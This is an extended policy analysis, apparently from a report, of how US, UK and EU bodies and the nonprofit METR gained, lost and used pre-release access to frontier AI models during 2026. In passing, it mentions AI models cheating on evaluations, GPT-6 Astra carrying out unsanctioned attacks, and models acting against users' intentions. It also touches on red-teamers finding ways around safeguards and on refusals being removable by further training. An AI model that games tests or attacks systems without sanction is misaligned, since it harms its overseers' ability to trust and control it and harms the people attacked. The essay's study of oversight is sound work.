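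Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, or to investigate a risk on a European scale, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

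It is unclear whether the office has used any of these powers on a frontier developer in the four months since it gained them. Requests for documents can stay confidential, so the office may have made some that are not widely known. The threat of a fine may also make developers cooperate before the office has to demand anything.

The Act does not, however, require a developer to get the office's approval before each release. Its duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, so a developer could avoid them by not selling a model there, though it would give up a large market. Legal power also doesn't make an office good at testing, and most of the methods in the Network's July 2026 guidance are British or American.

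### The order of 2 June

In May 2026, CAISI seemed to be gaining importance in Washington. It had just announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The day before the announcement, however, reports had emerged that the administration was considering more oversight of its own, including clearance of new models before release.

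On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It put three other agencies in charge of a new testing process: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. The order says they should consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST, but does not mention CAISI.

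The order gave the agencies 60 days to do two things. One was to develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet it, after consulting other officials. The other was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
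- give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose which partners get the model early.

The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public release. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. The order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

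The administration's reasons were mainly about security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. There is a good case for involving the NSA, which has deep expertise in hacking. A benchmark based on real weaknesses in important systems would be dangerous to publish, and keeping its questions secret also prevents them from leaking into a model's training data.

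But the benchmarks cover only hacking. The order sets up no similar process for biological or chemical weapons, or for models that act against their users' intentions, so it does not replace all of CAISI's work.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money, should assess the tests. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Adding another assessor would take time, and a developer may offer only 30 days. Publishing the criteria would take little effort and need not reveal anything about the benchmarks.

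The agencies finished the framework in August, but the administration had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for related records and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in early November the administration declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The framework can still influence the companies that take part in it, but other testers can't copy it while it remains secret.

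### An order to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises that report, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials responsible. The instruction followed growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share its findings within the government.

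This concern justifies some secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help an attacker, but it doesn't justify withholding every report. An institute can leave out dangerous details and still say how capable a model is, and AISI published findings on Mythos in April that security experts considered useful. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, some administration officials also believed the order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing.

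Criticism came from both parties in Congress. Republican senator Ted Budd argued in a letter released on 26 June that publishing research helps researchers and developers outside government (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together, with CAISI publishing its research where possible. He also noted that CAISI had warned the public about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

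In August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the House, complained in a letter that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Under the administration's own AI plan, the centre was supposed to study this and publish its findings where appropriate. Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to reply by 1 September with a justification for the halt.

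The halt was only partial, so some reports were too broad in saying that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Khanna's letter itself cites the assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI and AISI published together in July, and CAISI later published guidance on handling incidents during testing. The public mainly lost CAISI's assessments of American models, though CAISI had published few of those since 2024.

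### The export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos technology with extra safeguards, in the second week of June. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that it therefore had to disable both models for all its customers. An order limited to foreigners had this effect because a company selling a model online would struggle to check every user's nationality at short notice.

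The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) attributes the decision to the department's review of national security concerns.

CAISI had apparently tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, and CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. But Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence on the decision. Although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the controls, the people arguing over them were mostly close to the president. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although he did not directly oversee AI testing. Bessent and White House chief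 of staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

Much of this account comes from unnamed sources, who may have wanted to make themselves or their allies look important. CAISI's director also held technical meetings with Anthropic after the controls took effect, so CAISI's staff may have helped end the dispute. Still, it matters that a company with a safety concern went to the Treasury.

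Later in June, the government restricted the release of another developer's models without an export order. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of government-vetted organisations. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI called this restricted release the best way to work with the government towards a wider one, but opposed making such control over access permanent.

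### Voluntary testing or a licence?

The order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing, and the administration still calls its arrangements voluntary. By July, however, the government was approving the lists of organisations that could use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a CNBC report relayed in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The two companies had previously made these decisions themselves.

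Critics with different politics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation had warned that the voluntary programme would become compulsory, and its *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited the action against Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework voluntary "in name only". RANE warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

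Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully create a mandatory licence without a statute, that the order cites none, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But export controls rest on separate legislation that lets the government restrict access by foreigners, and in Anthropic's case that was enough to take two models off the American market too. After that, developers had good reason to treat a White House request as more than a suggestion.

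Critics also objected to how the administration had used this power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed with Anthropic that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but called the system "arbitrary" because the decision came after the release and followed no visible rules. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) said that cuts to federal agencies, mixed aims and openness to outside interests undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

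The administration may have wanted to punish Anthropic, which it had designated a supply chain risk earlier in 2026 after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". This could explain why Anthropic faced a legal order while OpenAI faced only a request. But hostility to Anthropic cannot explain why the government also limited OpenAI's model, so it probably did act partly out of fear of what the models could do. Publishing the test results and the threshold would have let outsiders judge this for themselves.

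### Closer to the White House

In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, Reuters reported, citing The Information. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes AI decisions. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If so, the White House had a part in running CAISI before the order to stop publishing.

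*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November carried by ABC News, described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The two reports may describe the same change at different stages, but neither establishes that CAISI has formally left the Commerce Department.

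Some critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both are possible. The events of June suggest that CAISI needed better access to decision-makers, which the new arrangement could provide. But if CAISI can't publish, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the White House followed its advice, ignored it or asked for a different answer.

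An institute can work closely with a head of government and still publish its results. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the British prime minister, and AISI has continued to publish unfavourable findings about companies whose cooperation the government wants. CAISI was in a weaker position because it also had little money, no permanent director after July and no law defining its duties.

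### Britain's month without early access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 without giving it to AISI. Jones (2026) reported the omission in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* on 9 September, the same day as Kelly. Later evidence points to the US government as the source of the decision, which at first seemed to be Anthropic's.

Anthropic's announcement said that the model was available only to a group of US organisations, and that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to other domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The government had been approving the lists of organisations that could use such models since July. On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US had tested them.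 *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that, according to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

Anthropic declined to comment, so it may have had other reasons, such as AISI's accident in July. But AISI had Mythos 5.1 with reduced safeguards by October, so the government's wishes are by far the more likely explanation. It is less clear whether Anthropic was free to refuse.

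On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not have access to test these models. This was the second such case in a month for Anthropic. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker because it rests mainly on the reported request, and OpenAI declined to comment. Also in September, AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra that it had run before OpenAI released the model.

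A senior US official gave Politico two reasons for the request. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners, a point that also appears in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official also said the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

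The security argument has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, a government will want to repair its own systems before more people have the model. AISI also usually requests a version without safeguards, which is especially valuable to a thief. But Britain is a close intelligence partner, and AISI might have found flaws that the American testers missed. The delay also meant AISI could not report flaws in these models before launch.

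The claim that this had always been the policy is harder to accept. AISI was the only foreign government body with access to Mythos in April, and Transformer found that the documents published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several flaws AISI had discovered. The US may have reviewed each of those models before allowing AISI to test them. If so, the policy in September was formally the same but left AISI no time to test before the launch.

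The restriction was brief. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), described this as a softer American stance on international AI safety efforts. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. The reversal appears to have had a practical effect, since in November AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

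The administration's reason for changing its mind is uncertain. Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had met at the United Nations on 22 September, and British officials had an obvious reason to object. If they persuaded Washington, the episode is evidence of Britain's diplomatic influence. But the administration may instead have decided that its own reviews no longer required the delay, or that the request was doing more harm than good.

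### Power, influence and reach

These events show that a state's power over developers is distinct from the influence of its testing institute and from the reach of a foreign institute. The United States had the most power, and could make Anthropic withdraw two models and persuade OpenAI to limit a third. Yet CAISI had only a small part in those decisions, and its staff found none of the flaws listed in the models' system cards.

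The system cards are imperfect evidence because CAISI may have reported classified findings privately. CAISI had found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent a year earlier, so a lack of ability does not fully explain the problem in 2026. If one government office has the expertise and another makes the decisions, even good tests may change little.

Britain had no legal power to block a model, but AISI had influence because developers acted on its findings and it was closely connected to the British officials responsible for cybersecurity. That influence did not protect AISI when the US government asked the developers to wait.

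AISI therefore needed consent from both the developer and the developer's home government to get access. The government's consent was easy to overlook while Washington was content to let AISI test American models. The lack of that consent in September would have affected any foreign institute in the same position, however skilled its staff. CAISI, by contrast, was small and often ignored, but it had the advantage that a review by its own government came first.

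The dispute is much better evidence about access than about AISI's influence on how others test, because a month was too little time for other testers to abandon AISI's methods and software. A ban lasting a year or two would have revealed more about that influence.

### What new laws could change

No British law compels developers to give AISI their models, and none seems imminent. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted agreement on international principles first. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Such an agreement could help AISI if the United States supported it, but would not necessarily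 give AISI a legal right to test anything.

In the United States, the more modest proposals concern CAISI itself. Transformer reported in July that the AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's existing duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. The act would make it harder for an administration to sideline the centre, but would not require developers to cooperate with it.

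A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. CAISI would license the independent organisations that audit developers. Developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. A dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws had already made the full bill unlikely to pass in this Congress.

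By early December, members of Congress had put forward stronger proposals, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares. None has become law. The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they require:

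- **FRONTIER Act:** it sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act:** developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for some unintended actions by their models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A law like these could connect the government's testers to its power over releases, which the events of June did not do. It would also give developers a known procedure and a chance to challenge a decision. But it could make the testers' work more political, since a finding could then stop a company's launch.

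A law requiring companies to submit frontier models for testing before selling them would help AISI less than it would help an American regulator. Parliament could pass such a law for models sold in Britain. But if the US government prohibited a company from sharing its model with foreigners, the company could not release it in Britain without disobeying one of the two governments, and would probably delay the release. The delay would protect British users from an untested model, but AISI would still be unable to test it.

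## Staff hired from AI companies

Even a tester with a legal right to a model needs people who can work out what it is able to do. Both AISI and CAISI hired some of these people from AI companies, but AISI put more of them in charge. This table lists the main technical leaders and, for CAISI, the directors:

| Person | Role | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Joined AISI in October 2023, chief technology officer from May 2024 | OpenAI |
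| Geoffrey Irving | AISI research director by May 2024, now chief scientist | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind |
| Chris Summerfield | AISI research director by May 2024 | University of Oxford and Google DeepMind |
| Yarin Gal | AISI research director by May 2024 | University of Oxford |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US institute, February 2024 to February 2025 | White House economic policy |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer of the US institute from February 2024 | NIST |
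| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the US institute from April 2024 | OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center |
| Collin Burns | CAISI director for four days in April 2026 | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Chris Fall | CAISI director, April to July 2026 | Energy Department, then the nonprofit MITRE |
| Arvind Raman | Acting CAISI director from July 2026 | Purdue University |

Neither institute publishes a breakdown of its staff by previous employer. Of the four research leaders that the AI Security Institute (AISI) named in May 2024, three had worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This is weak evidence about the other technical staff, because an institute has most reason to advertise its best-known recruits. AISI also drew on government expertise through an advisory board that included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser.

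In 2018, Irving and Christiano wrote an OpenAI paper with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The paper proposed that AI systems debate each other so that a human judge could spot false claims. Six years later, Irving and Christiano held senior posts at the two institutes that jointly tested an Anthropic model before its release.

### Pay and hiring rules

AISI's job adverts in 2024 and 2025 offered researchers packages of £65,000 to £145,000. Ordinary civil service pay was less than half of the top figure, and a "technical talent allowance" made up the rest. The allowance let AISI pay a good engineer more than most senior officials without changing the whole department's pay scale. The adverts also encouraged applications from people who did not meet the civil service's usual nationality rules.

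In the United States, the standard federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. NIST's own pay bands give managers more freedom over starting salaries but have the same ceiling. The government can approve higher pay for critical posts, but only case by case. Most federal jobs are open only to US citizens, which excludes many of the AI researchers who work in the country. CAISI can borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits under a federal exchange scheme that does not cover companies.

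The pay ceilings at AISI and CAISI are closer than they look in pounds and dollars. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's top package is worth about $189,000. AISI also has the advantage of recruiting mainly in London, where fewer employers offer very high pay for AI research, while CAISI competes with companies in and around San Francisco. AISI announced a San Francisco office in May 2024, partly to reach the same people, and then faced the same competition.

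Nonprofits have this problem too. Beth Barnes, who previously worked at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit METR, explains in *quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier developers, because developers' arguments about safety increasingly depend on details of how they train their models.

### What developers' former staff know

Someone who has trained a model knows where its behaviour comes from. Refusals, for instance, mostly come from a late stage of training, and a fairly small amount of further training can remove them. A tester who knows this will not take a refusal as a sign that the model lacks the ability, and will ask for a version without that stage instead of spending a short access period rewording prompts.

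Elicitation also improves with practice, and some outside evidence suggests AISI was good at it early on. In May 2024, AISI reported that its agents placed it among the top three teams on GAIA, a public test in which AI assistants answer questions by browsing the web and using other tools. AISI had not trained the underlying models, so its ranking depended largely on what its staff built around them.

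Testers who have worked on a model launch can better judge which repairs to ask for. A developer can usually change a filter or ban an account within days, but retraining the model may take too long if the flaw is found a week before release. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in one day, while Anthropic's redesign of its safeguards was a much larger job.

Personal trust is harder to document. A company takes a risk when it shares a model without safeguards, and it may be more willing to do so with people whose judgement and discretion its staff already know. That could help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI so much access. But Google DeepMind gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release, even though Irving and Summerfield had both worked at the company.

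Much of the institutes' influential work also came from people who had never worked for a frontier developer. JJ Allaire, who led the work on Inspect, had previously worked in statistical software. SpecterOps, a security company, helped build the cyber ranges, and RAND ran the trial with less skilled attackers. Tabassi had led work on NIST's general framework for managing AI risks before the US institute existed. Xander Davies, who led AISI's red team in 2025, had joined the institute soon after finishing a computer science degree at Harvard.

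Davies is the hardest example for the staffing explanation to account for, because developers have given the institutes most credit for this kind of work, finding ways around safeguards. A talented newcomer can apparently learn to attack a model without having trained one. But Davies joined an organisation whose leaders knew what access to request, so the case does not show that AISI could have managed without those leaders.

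### CAISI's three leaders of 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI. At OpenAI, Burns had studied how a weaker AI model might supervise a stronger one, and he had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic.

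The only reason quoted in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) is that the department wanted to go in another direction. The article describes Burns as still going through the process of joining. According to the Washington Post, as relayed by MeriTalk, the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The Post's explanation fits the circumstances better, because Anthropic was in a legal battle with the administration over its limits on military use of its models.

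It is odd that the White House discovered this so late, since Burns's LinkedIn profile listed the job. The most likely explanation is that the Commerce Department appointed him without checking properly with the White House. Officials later cited poor coordination with the department as a reason for bringing CAISI's leaders closer to the president.

Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had a conventional career in government science. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research. He then spent nearly four years at MITRE, which does technical research for the government. He knew how federal laboratories work and had security experience, but had not worked for a frontier developer.

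Fall resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* quotes a Commerce official as saying that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department did not say this in April, when it announced him as the centre's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. He may have privately agreed to a short term, but no public evidence from the time of his appointment supports the official's account.

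Arvind Raman then became acting director. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue, was also running NIST, where he had been sworn in as director on 30 June. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

These changes had less visible effect on CAISI's testing than one might expect. The centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, under Fall. It tested Kimi K3 with AISI in July, the month Fall left, and published guidance on incidents in the autumn, while it had no permanent director. Technical staff can evidently keep tests going for some months while the leadership changes. The halt to most of CAISI's public reports began in June, while Fall was in charge, and had a different cause.

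The damage may have been greater in ways outsiders can't see. A director argues for the centre when other agencies want to take over its work, and CAISI had no secure director during a year when the government was deciding who should test frontier models. Burns's removal may also have discouraged applicants, because a researcher thinking of leaving Anthropic for CAISI had reason to fear that the White House would object, however good their work was.

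CAISI's year is a poor test of the staffing explanation. Burns left before he could do anything, so nobody can compare his leadership with Fall's. The quality of the evaluations depended more on the people who ran them, and there is no public record of how many of those people left.

### METR's access without a state

METR is a better comparison because it has much of the institutes' expertise but is not part of a government. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. If state backing were essential, developers should have little reason to give METR access to their models or adopt its ideas.

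METR, a nonprofit, helped develop the idea of tying a company's safeguards to capability thresholds, and says that many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. In 2025 it also introduced the time horizon as a measure of progress, and AISI now uses a version of it to measure progress in hacking.

METR also tests unreleased models. In June 2026, it published an evaluation of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR said its tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability. It relied partly on information from Anthropic to conclude that progress was roughly in line with the earlier trend.

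Britain's AISI reportedly had no access to Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, because of the White House's request. *Updates*, from the American nonprofit METR, lists a summary of METR's pre-deployment evaluation of the model, published on launch day. AISI's state backing did not help in this case, and the difficulty arose because AISI was part of a foreign state.

METR receives some money from governments. AISI is among its funders, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. Most of its money comes from donations, though, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is more than four times CAISI's funding for 2026, although donors may pay it over several years.

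### The November assessment

METR obtained its deepest access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study, which took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

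They also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public report would have left readers more certain that the speedup was below a factor of 2 than Anthropic's own evidence justified.

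METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was a combined benchmark score, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's staff would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

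Interpreting this evidence took expertise, because a score can rise faster when AI is helping researchers, when the company has hired well, or when an earlier slow period makes recent progress look unusual. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. A team that knew nothing about training would have had to accept the company's explanation or leave the rise unexplained.

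Anthropic could decline METR's requests for data and remove any non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions, say that redactions had occurred, and identify those that mattered to its findings.

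Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. This is credible, since a competitor would gain from knowing which research methods had worked, and wider knowledge of them could also increase the danger that METR was studying. But the same reason could be given for redacting nearly any detailed evidence about progress, and Anthropic was using it to redact an assessment of itself. No neutral person with access to both versions had a role in checking whether each redaction was necessary.

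The study had other limits. METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, a weakness critics also see in AISI.

Nonetheless, METR disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By then, Anthropic had widened its cooperation with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported in October that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's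 offices on company equipment.

METR's record shows that a tester can win access, and influence how companies manage risk, without being part of a government. It is unclear how much of this is due to staff, because METR depends on developers' consent as heavily as AISI does. METR's staff also can't replace everything a state provides. They don't have GCHQ's knowledge of attackers, and METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, thieves stole a key to public AI models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either incident.

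Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture, a large consulting firm that has never trained frontier models, as another of the company's evaluators. Accenture's work may provide a clearer test of the staffing explanation. Experience at a developer will look less important if Accenture's evaluators get similar access and find as much as METR's do, and more important if they mostly confirm what Anthropic tells them.

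### Conflicts of interest

People who move from a developer to an institute may bring the developer's assumptions with them. They may focus on the dangers that developers already discuss, treat the planned launch date as fixed, or take a former colleague's word for something they should check. Some may still own shares in the company, and others may hope to return to it. All of this can bias honest people, which makes the bias hard for them to notice.

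The clearest example of a harmful shared assumption is AISI's accident in July 2026. AISI followed the common practice in frontier testing of allowing open internet access and disabling hacking filters, which exposed it to a danger that the developers had not controlled either. People with a background in a field such as laboratory safety might have questioned the default internet access sooner. But AISI's staff may have adopted the practice for convenience, so the accident is not proof that former developers brought it with them.

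An institute that hired only people without such experience would depend on the companies in a different way. Its staff would have to ask the company which version of the model to test, whether a poor score was plausible and whether a proposed fix was feasible. A company can easily mislead such testers, even unintentionally. Former insiders are better placed to recognise a weak answer, but this helps only if they are willing to point it out. AISI's published findings on cheating and on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks suggest that its staff were willing to do so.

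Formal rules deal better with officials' financial interests than with their habits of thought. US criminal law bars officials from taking part in a specific matter that would affect their finances, so someone who owns shares in a developer generally has to sell them or stay out of decisions about that company. Under a separate ethics rule, officials should stay out of specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part.

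Anthropic was one of CAISI's main partners, and without an authorisation Burns would probably have had to leave decisions about its models to a deputy for up to a year. This was a legitimate but manageable concern about his appointment, and it does not explain why the administration chose him and then removed him within days.

British civil servants must declare relevant interests, and their department can exclude them from decisions that would create a conflict of interest. AISI does not publish a list of which staff stay out of which tests. Such a list would help outsiders judge whether a former OpenAI employee had led the testing of an OpenAI model.

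Under its own rules, METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts large amounts of free model use. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. During the November assessment, a member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work.

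People also move from the institutes and government to AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025, the year after she signed the agreement that gave the institute access to Anthropic's models. Rishi Sunak, who had obtained the companies' first promises of access as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. There is no evidence that either treated a company leniently in the hope of a job, but because such moves are possible, the public has reason to ask whether officials do.

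The rules restrict what people can do in their next job more than which job they can take. Former US officials can join a new employer but may never represent it to the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part. In Britain, officials may need approval for an outside job for up to two years after leaving, and the approval often comes with a ban on lobbying, as Sunak's did. A complete ban on joining developers would protect the institutes' independence, but it would also deter many of the researchers they most want, who would be giving up far higher pay and the chance to return to it.
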